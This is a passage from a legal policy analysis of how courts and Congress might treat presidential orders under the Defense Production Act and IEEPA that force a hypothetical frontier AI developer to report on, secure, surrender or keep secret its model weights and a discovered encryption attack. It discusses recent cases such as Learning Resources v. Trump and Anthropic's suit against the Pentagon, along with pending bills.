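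Section 1702(c) of IEEPA, which Congress added in 2001, lets the government show classified information to the judge without showing it to the other side. That information could decide a secrecy case. The developer knows how the attack works, but only the government may know whether a foreign intelligence service has already found it. If one has, secrecy protects the banks and hospitals much less, and publication might help them. The developer would have to argue this without seeing the evidence.

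Courts have put some limits on the government's use of classified evidence that the other party can't see. In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Treasury* (2012), a federal appeals court in California held that Treasury should have considered giving an Oregon charity an unclassified summary, or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see the evidence. Such steps should be easier with a frontier developer. Lin's order notes that Anthropic already held a Top Secret facility clearance when the Pentagon turned against it. She also rejected the government's suggestion that sensitive information had kept it from notifying the company, since officials had filed their entire record on the public docket.

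Title I of the DPA has no equivalent of section 1702(c), though judges sometimes examine classified evidence privately without a statute authorizing it. The government could also claim the state secrets privilege, but a successful claim normally removes the evidence from the case, so officials would have to justify the order without it.

### The tariff decision

The Supreme Court decided *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* on 20 February 2026. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then used IEEPA to impose tariffs, including a duty of at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners. The act lets the President "regulate" the "importation" of property in which a foreigner has an interest. The government read those two words, which are separated by sixteen others in the statute, as a power to tax any import at any rate for any length of time.

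The Court rejected that reading by six votes to three. All six justices joined the part of Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion that interpreted the text. IEEPA lists nine things the President may do, such as block, compel and prohibit, and imposing tariffs is not one of them. Many other statutes let officials "regulate" something, but the government could not identify one in which the word included a power to tax. The government's reading would also have made IEEPA partly unconstitutional, because the same clause covers exports, which the Constitution forbids taxing. And no president had found a tariff power in the act during its first half century.

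Only Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine. They thought Congress would not have delegated such a large power in vague words, and refused to make an exception for emergency laws. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson considered the doctrine unnecessary because ordinary interpretation led to the same result. Clarence Thomas, Samuel Alito and Brett Kavanaugh dissented.

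A developer that relied only on the major questions doctrine would therefore start with three votes. It might gain more from the dissenters in Kavanaugh's group, who had joined earlier major questions decisions and objected to using the doctrine in foreign affairs. They could view a DPA order about an American company's conduct at home differently. The government would answer that secrecy is a matter of national security, where they also favor giving the President discretion. Kagan's group is also hard to predict. Gorsuch complained in his concurrence that these justices had read broad grants of power generously in earlier cases, including one on canceling student debt, but read IEEPA narrowly.

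### Does its reasoning reach a secrecy order?

The developer would first point out that neither statute expressly allows the President to silence an American company about its own discovery, and that no president is known to have used either law that way. Congress did expressly grant such a power in the Atomic Energy Act and the Invention Secrecy Act, but with conditions and limits, much as it capped the rate or duration of tariffs when it delegated the power to impose them. The Court's point about export taxes also has a close parallel here, because many uses of a power to ban publication would be unconstitutional.

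The government would reply that tariffs were a special case. IEEPA lets the President "prevent or prohibit" a "transfer" or "exportation", even if it does not mention taxes. The Court itself described blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as ordinary uses of the act. Roberts also emphasized that the Constitution gives the tariff power to Congress alone in peacetime, and he left open how the doctrine applies to other powers that touch foreign affairs. A secrecy order might also have a much smaller economic effect, costing one company a few months of sales, whereas the government had said the tariffs would cut the national deficit by $4 trillion.

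The government has the better argument if the order stops a sale of weights to a foreign buyer, because the text describes a ban on exports, but the developer's case is stronger if the order stops it from publishing a paper in the United States. The small cost of a single order would not help the government much in the publication case, because reading the text to allow that order would also let a president silence any company about any discovery that worried him.

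The tariff comparison is harder to apply to the DPA. IEEPA's tariff power depended on a strained reading of "regulate", but Congress wrote Title I of the DPA to make companies do things they would not otherwise do. Rozenshtein calls the DPA "an explicit economic-direction statute", while warning that a demand becomes harder to defend the further it moves from priority access to existing products. By that reasoning, a secrecy order would be harder to defend because it is far from a demand for priority access.

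One passage in *Learning Resources* gives the government some help under the DPA. The government had cited *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), which let the President charge license fees on imported oil under a different trade law. The 2026 majority distinguished that case partly because that law let the President take whatever action he deemed necessary to adjust imports, while IEEPA has no such language. Title I of the DPA does. But the Court also distinguished the case because nearby text in the trade law referred to duties. The DPA's closest reference to secrecy is the confidentiality clause in section 705, which protects companies that give information to the government.

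### Decisions that favor presidents

The most useful precedent for the government is *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the case on frozen Iranian assets. It also concerned President Reagan's decision to suspend Americans' lawsuits against Iran and send the claims to an international tribunal. The Court found that IEEPA's text did not authorize this decision, but upheld it because presidents had settled claims against foreign governments for well over a century and Congress had passed laws that accepted the practice.

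A government lawyer could argue that history can likewise fill the gaps in a secrecy order's legal basis. That argument is fairly strong for exports of model weights, since presidents have used emergency powers to control exports of technical information for decades with Congress's knowledge. It is weak for a discovery that Americans want to discuss with each other, because there is hardly any history of using those powers to restrict such discussion. Roberts also made the 1981 case less useful to the government in 2026 by calling it "exceedingly narrow" and collecting five passages in which the 1981 Court had warned against applying it widely.

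*Haig v. Agee*, decided the same week as *Dames & Moore*, is closer to a secrecy case. Philip Agee, a former CIA officer, was traveling abroad and exposing the agency's agents, so the State Department revoked his passport. The passport law did not mention revoking a passport for that reason, but the Supreme Court inferred the power from a long-standing policy that Congress had left alone. It also held that the First Amendment did not protect Agee's campaign to expose agents. The government could rely on that reasoning to defend an AI secrecy order. The developer could answer that Agee had promised the CIA not to publish its secrets without permission, and that the government took away his passport but did not order him to be silent.

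In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Court accepted the President's stated security reasons for a travel ban with little scrutiny. It was interpreting an immigration law that gave him express power to keep foreigners out. Similar deference would help the government show that publication was dangerous, but showing danger would not give the President power to forbid publication if he did not already have it.

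### What Anthropic's lawsuits add

In her final ruling, on 27 August 2026, Lin found that the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for publicly criticizing its views on military AI, and that the government had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She also held that Anthropic did not fit the statute Hegseth had used, which defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin thought that openly insisting on contract terms did not pose that danger. She treated Hegseth's earlier threat to use the DPA as evidence that the stated reasons were not genuine.

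The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, ruling two to one under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude to stop it from performing national security work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority found "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

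On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words showed that it had different threats in mind. The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

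These cases show that an AI company can get a court to examine a national security decision closely, but can also lose when judges trust the Pentagon's predictions. They are less informative about secrecy orders, because both concerned whom the Pentagon may keep out of its supply chain. Even Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another AI vendor, but a government that forbids a company to publish isn't acting as a customer. The developer also could not count on having the kind of evidence that helped Anthropic in San Francisco. If officials wrote a careful memorandum about the encryption attack, gave the developer a hearing and did not insult it on social media, a retaliation claim would probably fail, and the case would depend on whether the statute authorized the order.

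### The Sable pipeline

The DPA itself reached court in a dispute over oil. Sable Offshore operates platforms off Santa Barbara and a pipeline that shut down after a 2015 spill. California opposed a restart. In June 2026, a state appeals court upheld an injunction the California Coastal Commission had won against Sable's pipeline work (Green 2026, *Appeals Court Upholds California Coastal Commission Injunction Against Sable*). But the Trump administration had invoked the DPA to support the restart, and oil was flowing again.

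On 19 August a federal judge agreed to change a consent decree, a court-approved settlement that governed any restart (Farah, 2026, *Court allows Sable Offshore to keep carrying oil*). The ruling let Sable Offshore keep pumping under the federal order and moved oversight from state to federal officials. According to Velie (2026, *Company can pump oil off Santa Barbara coast, judge rules*), the judge also fined the company $1.4 million for breaching the decree and required it to report to California twice a year.

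The dispute continued after the August ruling. California had filed a separate suit in July against a federal permit for the pipeline (Gillies, 2026, *Attorney General Challenges Legality of Trump Administration's Special Permit for Sable Offshore*). Law360's *Feds Gain Ground In Energy Permit Turf War With States* predicted that the ruling would embolden the administration but not settle whether such orders are lawful. In September, Trump expanded the Interior Department's DPA authority over energy projects (Fernandez, 2026, *Trump expands federal power over energy production as Sable pipeline fight continues*).

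Sable's case is a poor test of compulsion because the company wanted to do what the government ordered. The order also increased the supply of a fuel, which is much closer to the DPA's original purpose than withholding a model is. A judge who accepts the order has not decided whether Title I can make an unwilling company keep quiet.

The Sable ruling matters more for state law. California requires large AI developers to publish safety information about new models and report serious incidents to the state, though it allows some redactions for national security. A federal secrecy order could conflict with those duties, and the government would cite Sable as a case where a DPA order prevailed over a state's objections. A developer that disliked the state's rules might welcome the order and have no reason to sue. California might then be the only party willing to challenge the secrecy.

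### Forced technical work, free speech and property

An access-control order might require the developer to write new security software. The developer could then cite the 2016 New York ruling for Apple in a dispute over a locked iPhone. The judge concluded that the government wanted "authority that Congress chose not to confer", as Rozenshtein quotes him. The decision has limited weight because it came from a magistrate judge and did not involve the DPA. It is also irrelevant to an order that requires no work, such as an order not to publish.

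Constitutional claims would influence the case even if the judge never decided them, because courts usually prefer a reading of a statute that avoids constitutional questions. Where the DPA or IEEPA is unclear, these claims would make a judge more likely to find that the statute does not give the President the power. A company could challenge a secrecy order as a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it happens, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and several justices emphasized that Congress had not authorized such an injunction. In 1979 a judge did stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but he could rely on the Atomic Energy Act, and the government dropped the case after others published similar information.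 The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes, so a judge who read the DPA to allow the seizure of a model worth billions of dollars might commit the Treasury to spending that Congress never approved.

### Which demands would survive?

If the developer challenged all four demands and the courts reached final judgment, the demands would probably rank as follows, from most to least likely to survive.

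1. *Reporting.* Section 705 of the DPA grants this power in plain words, and courts have long enforced official demands for information that are relevant and reasonably specific. A judge might narrow a vague question about "risks", but would probably uphold one about who can reach the weights.
2. *Access controls.* These restrict what the company does with its files more than what it says, so they raise fewer free speech problems. They would fare best when attached to a real defense contract or a foreign transaction, and worst as a general security rule or a demand to redesign the company's systems.
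3. *Government custody.* The Pentagon has a respectable argument for buying one copy of the weights through a priority order, and payment would answer part of the property claim. An order to surrender every copy would probably fail, since *Youngstown* stands in the way.
4. *Nondisclosure.* A ban on selling the weights abroad might survive under IEEPA. A ban on describing the encryption attack has the worst prospects of any order here, because Title I does not mention silence, IEEPA exempts information, and the First Amendment would make judges reluctant to fill the gap.

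Custody and nondisclosure rank close together, and their ranking might reverse if the President wanted every copy of the weights but only a short delay in publication.

The ranking could also be quite different in the first weeks. A judge can pause a transfer of weights without much risk, because the files stay where they are and the government can collect them later. But if a judge pauses a ban on publication, the secret could become public the same day. Judges may therefore be slowest to suspend the nondisclosure order, even though it has the weakest legal basis.

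## How could Congress limit these powers or write new ones?

Congress can let most of the DPA expire on 11 December 2026 by not extending it again. IEEPA has no expiry date, so Congress would have to pass a law to narrow it, probably over the President's veto.

### The December deadline

The DPA was due to lapse on 30 September 2026, but Congress extended it to 11 December 2026 through section 2004 of a stopgap funding law (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The Senate passed the stopgap 90–6 on 8 August and the House passed it 370–48 on 1 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. It became law the next day, before the DPA could lapse.

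The DPA was therefore valid law when the administration invoked it in October, but the administration was using the act's spending power. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) traces the money for several projects to $1 billion that Congress set aside in its July 2025 budget law. After Trump signed findings that natural gas capacity and the electric grid were essential to national defense, the Energy Department offered $42 million for a gas pipeline to New York and up to $50 million for power transmission in Virginia and West Virginia. On 22 October Trump announced another $150 million for gasoline and diesel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026). Companies can turn down subsidies, so these projects don't set a precedent for giving orders to an unwilling AI developer.

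Four sections of the act never expire: section 104, which bars wage and price controls without Congress's approval, section 707 on protection from lawsuits, section 708 on voluntary agreements, and section 721 on foreign acquisitions. If the rest lapsed, rival AI developers could still agree under section 708 to keep an attack on encryption secret, but Commerce could not use Title I to order one of them to keep it secret.

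The legal status of section 705, the information power used in 2023, is less certain. Under its own text, it remains in force for two years after the act ceases to be in effect, but the expiry clause does not list it among the permanent sections. A company could reasonably contest a demand for information made during a lapse.

Another stopgap funding law is likely. In *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, Trapnell (2026) reports that the White House has suggested funding the government through 31 March 2027, while some Democrats prefer a date in February. The new law would extend the DPA only if it included a clause like section 2004.

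If Congress extended Title I only to 31 March 2027, the hypothetical developer's secrecy order, which runs from 4 January to 30 June, would lose its legal basis about halfway through. The government could still prosecute a violation from February, because federal law preserves penalties incurred before a temporary statute expires, but it could not use the expired power to keep the company silent in May. The expiry clause preserves contracts made under the act, so security terms in a rated contract would be more likely to last than a secrecy order alone.

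Congress is unlikely to let the DPA lapse permanently. The Congressional Research Service counts at least two lapses in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025, and Congress revived the act both times. The expiration deadline gives members who want to change the act a regular chance to demand amendments in return for their votes.

### What H.R. 7688 would change

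The main proposal for such changes is H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026. Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced it on 25 February with sponsors from both parties. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 and sent it to the full House on 15 April. The bill would extend the DPA to 30 September 2031.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) adds an emergency condition to subsection (b) of section 101, which covers only control of the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service describes the limit more broadly, saying the bill would allow the President to use Title I only for a national emergency that he has declared, a declared natural disaster, or a public health emergency.

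On that reading, even without an emergency, the Pentagon could still place a priority order for an AI model, and an official could still attach security terms to a real defense contract. The new condition would apply most clearly to a ban on releasing the developer's weights, if a court regarded the ban as control of a civilian market. A committee that wanted to restrict every use of Title I would need to put the condition in subsection (a), which contains the powers.

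Even where the condition applied, a determined President could usually meet it. The National Emergencies Act does not define an emergency, and dozens of declared emergencies are in force. The President could cite the 2015 emergency over foreign cyberattacks and explain that criminals would use the encryption attack against hospitals. H.R. 7688 requires only that he use the powers "to address" a declared emergency. It omits IEEPA's rules that the threat must come largely from abroad and that a new threat needs a new declaration.

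The condition would still have some value. The National Emergencies Act requires the President to tell Congress which statutes he is using, and this duty would probably cover Title I once its use depended on an emergency. Congress would learn from a notice adding Title I to the cyber emergency that officials were preparing to control the distribution of something, though not what the developer had discovered.

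H.R. 7688 would also limit control of a civilian market to one year. The President could add up to 180 days after personally reporting to Congress that the extension was essential. This limit would allow six months of secrecy but rule out a permanent ban on open weights.

The bill's changes to section 705 might restrain officials more. It would cut the words "or appropriate, in his discretion" from the President's power to demand information, and would require that information demanded for an industry study be "essential" to that study. Commerce could still ask how many frontier models a company was training, but it would have more trouble defending a question about whether a model could copy itself. The bill would also forbid demands for sensitive personal information, so a developer might refuse to provide detailed files on the employees who can access its model weights.

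Some provisions favor the government. The maximum fine for disobeying a Title I order or an information demand would rise tenfold, to $100,000, which is still small for a frontier developer. Agencies could waive or revise regulations to speed the purchase of certain critical technologies under Title I. That could weaken the protections in Commerce's rules, including a company's right to refuse an order for something it does not sell. The bill borrows its definition of critical technologies from the law on foreign acquisitions, which relies heavily on export control lists. No entry for frontier weights is now in effect on those lists, so a model might fall outside the definition until Commerce controlled it again.

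The bill would send every civil challenge under the act directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. A developer could no longer sue before a district judge in San Francisco, as Anthropic did in the case it won, and would have to start in the court where Anthropic lost in September. Skipping the district court could save months, which would help a company facing a six-month order. But appeals judges normally work from the agency's written record without hearing witnesses, so officials would have more control over the evidence.

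H.R. 7688 contains little about AI specifically. It would create a subcommittee on emerging technology within the interagency Defense Production Act Committee to study how new technologies, including AI and cryptography, affect national defense and how agencies and industries could use them. The subcommittee could discuss a dangerous model in its annual analysis, but it would have no power over the company that built the model.

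Another provision is more useful against secret orders. Each year, agencies would have to list every action they had taken under Titles I and III, including priority ratings and allocations, and the committee would pass those reports to Congress. Members might learn of an order that the developer had obeyed quietly, but because the reports would be annual, the order could easily have expired by then.

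### The Senate and the annual defense bill

By 13 August 2026, no senator had introduced a companion bill to H.R. 7688, according to the Congressional Research Service. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will expire. Davidson could reintroduce his bill the same week, but the committee would have to approve it again.

The annual defense bill offers a faster route, because Congress passes one almost every year. According to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on Bipartisan Reauthorization of Defense Production Act* (2025), the previous bill included a DPA renewal by Senators Tim Scott, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat. In June 2026, Davidson proposed adding the DPA Modernization Act to the House defense bill, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Members file far more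 amendments than the House considers, and there is no clear sign that it adopted this one.

Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, report that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill, while the Senate version had only passed committee. The two chambers could still add DPA language when they negotiate the final text.

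Several AI amendments to the House bill would require reports or strategies, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*. One would have the Pentagon plan how to adopt AI more widely and another would require an assessment of the threat of AI-powered attacks on military bases, but neither would let the government control a private model.

An amendment from Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, comes closer to a secrecy rule. It would bar the Defense Department from signing contracts with providers that give advance notice of cybersecurity vulnerabilities to entities based in countries of concern. The House adopted it by voice vote as part of a group of amendments. If the hypothetical developer wanted Pentagon contracts, it could not privately warn a Chinese bank about the encryption attack before everyone else. It could probably still publish the attack to everyone at once, since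 nobody would get advance notice. Congress can thus use contract conditions to obtain limited secrecy without giving the President power to forbid speech.

### Objections from both parties

Members of both parties have objected to using the DPA on AI companies, though usually when the other party held the White House. In March 2024 a Republican-led House subcommittee held a hearing called *White House Overreach on AI* about Biden's reporting order and his use of the DPA to support it. That summer the Republican Party platform promised to repeal the order. Republicans complained that a law for producing military supplies had become a way to regulate a new industry.

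In February 2026, two Democrats, Warren and Senator Andy Kim of New Jersey, issued a statement opposing the Pentagon's threat to use the act against Anthropic. Both sit on the Senate Banking Committee, which is responsible for the DPA. Warren supported the act itself. Two months earlier she had called it an important tool for supply chains and emergencies and promised to keep fighting for its responsible use.

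Republicans who disliked Biden's questions and Democrats who disliked Hegseth's threat might both vote for an amendment stating that Title I does not let the President change a product's safety features or forbid a company to publish. But members tend to see the dangers of a broad power after their party no longer controls it, and they often want to use it themselves. The Congressional Research Service notes that some members opposed Biden's spending on clean energy under the act, while others had pressed Trump to use it sooner during the COVID-19 pandemic.

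### Ending an emergency

If the President relied on IEEPA, Congress could try to end the emergency behind the order. The National Emergencies Act gives such a resolution unusual priority. Once a member introduces it, the committee has 15 calendar days to report it, and the chamber must then vote within three more. Senators cannot filibuster it, so a simple majority is enough to pass it in the Senate.

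The President's veto makes it difficult for Congress to end an emergency. The original 1976 law let Congress do so by a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the President. The Supreme Court held in 1983, in *INS v. Chadha*, that Congress generally cannot make binding decisions that way. In 1985, Congress replaced the procedure with a joint resolution, which the President can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber.

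Trump's emergency declaration over the Mexican border shows how hard it is for Congress to override a veto. In early 2019 the House voted 245–182 to end the emergency, and the Senate agreed 59–41, with 12 Republicans joining the Democrats. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House's 248–181 vote to override him fell 38 votes short of two-thirds. Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency in 2023, but only because President Biden signed the resolution.

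House leaders can also avoid a vote on ending an emergency. In March 2025 the House stopped the 15-day clock for resolutions against certain tariff emergencies by adopting a rule that the remaining days of that year's session would not count as calendar days. A House majority that wanted to protect an AI secrecy order could do the same.

Even if Congress ended the emergency, the developer might still be bound to secrecy. The President could reissue the order under Title I, which today requires no emergency, or rely on export law. H.R. 7688 would partly close this gap by requiring an emergency for some Title I orders.

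Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, proposed a stronger reform in 2019. Under his ARTICLE ONE Act, an emergency would have ended after 30 days unless a majority in both chambers voted to continue it, so the President's opponents would no longer have needed two-thirds to end it. But the bill exempted most emergencies that rely only on IEEPA, so it would have done little to limit an IEEPA order on model weights.

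Congress could also amend IEEPA. One sentence could settle whether the exemption for informational materials covers model weights, and another could replace the reference to repealed export law. Clearer language might as easily expand the President's power as limit it, because a Congress worried about China could exclude weights from the exemption.

### Money and hearings

A spending limit is often easier to pass than a resolution ending an emergency, because the President needs the funding bill that contains it. Congress could bar agencies from spending money to issue or enforce any order that forbids an AI company to publish its own research. The limit would matter even though a secrecy order costs almost nothing to write, because the officials who draft and defend it need salaries. Section 157 of the September stopgap funding bill, printed in the Congressional Record, similarly barred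 officials from issuing a particular rule on federal grants before 11 December.

Limits that Congress writes into a funding law usually last only as long as that law. Members who insist on such a limit also risk a government shutdown if the President refuses to sign the bill.

The stopgap already bars the Defense Department from using stopgap funds to start most projects that had no money in fiscal year 2026. This limit could affect access controls, because officials who wanted to attach security terms to a Pentagon contract for the developer's model would have to fit that contract into an existing AI program or find other money.

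H.R. 7688 would loosen some spending controls and tighten others. The DPA Fund could carry over $2 billion a year instead of $750 million, and purchases and subsidies above the notification threshold would no longer need an act of Congress. But officials would lose the power to waive the law's other conditions in an emergency, and Congress would learn more about the spending.

Hearings have no direct legal effect on an order, but they can create political pressure against it. Committees can subpoena documents, question officials under oath and hold closed sessions on classified subjects. H.R. 7688 would require the committee's executive director, or the head of an agency using the act, to testify after each annual report.

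A closed hearing would let members ask whether banks were replacing their encryption while the developer stayed silent. The administration might hesitate to tell them much, because the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress. In 1971, Senator Mike Gravel used that protection to read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee meeting.

### Bills written for frontier AI

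Congress could also replace these improvised uses with a statute for dangerous models. In September 2025, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a testing program in the Energy Department. Developers of the largest models would have to take part before releasing them, or face penalties of at least $1 million a day.

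The bill would give the department a clear power to demand a copy of the hypothetical developer's model weights, code and training data. But the ban on release applies to companies that fail to take part in the program. The bill does not expressly let the department reject a model because it performed dangerously in a test. Nor does it require developers to keep discoveries secret, so the hypothetical developer could participate fully and still publish its attack on encryption.

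The bill mentions full custody only as a later possibility. It would require the department to propose options for managing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and it names nationalization as one option. The bill has no special rules on judicial review, so a company would probably rely on the Administrative Procedure Act to challenge a demand for its weights.

An earlier bill, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, dealt more directly with security. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced it in December 2024, and it died when that Congress ended weeks later. It would have required frontier developers to meet cybersecurity standards and obtain federal clearance before release. A clear duty like this would let the government require access controls without buying anything.

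Anthropic had been circulating its own confidential proposal in Congress when Politico published a draft of it in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), outside evaluators would need no license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it. Safety advocates considered the draft too weak.

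Under the DPA or IEEPA, the President issues an order and the company has to persuade a judge to lift it, whereas Anthropic's draft would let a developer release its model unless officials persuaded a judge first. That would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but it could be slow in a real emergency, and the "imminent" standard would be hard to meet. A model that can help attackers find weaknesses in hospital encryption might be very dangerous even if officials couldn't prove that a catastrophe was imminent. The reported terms would also give the government power over a model but not over a paper describing what the model found, and they don't include government custody of the weights.

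Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlined a broader law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside laboratories. Under the plan, the government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Trump adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

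These proposals concern how fast companies develop AI more than what they disclose. A power to block training would come too late for the hypothetical developer, which has already trained its model. The waiting period would limit how the company used the model in its own research, but would not by itself stop the company from releasing it or describing the encryption attack. Evaluators inside the laboratory might tell officials about the attack within days, much sooner than quarterly reports would have. But more people would then know the secret, so the law would need to bind the evaluators to confidentiality. The proposals include neither a general duty of silence for companies nor a transfer of weights to the government.

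Congress would have to write a nondisclosure power separately, and the law on national security letters offers a partial model. The FBI uses these letters to demand customer records from banks and communications companies, and it can forbid the recipient to disclose the demand. Since 2015, a recipient has been able to object by notifying the government, which then has 30 days to ask a court to enforce the ban. In 2017, a federal appeals court in California upheld these rules against a First Amendment challenge.

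A similar procedure for AI could let officials briefly delay publication while they prepared their evidence, then require them to convince a judge that a longer delay was necessary. This procedure would be harder to defend than the rules on FBI letters, because a letter's recipient learns the secret from the government, while the hypothetical developer made its own discovery. Other researchers might also want to check that discovery or use it to protect their systems. A careful statute would therefore cover only narrow kinds of information, set a firm end date and let the company warn the people who must repair the weakness.
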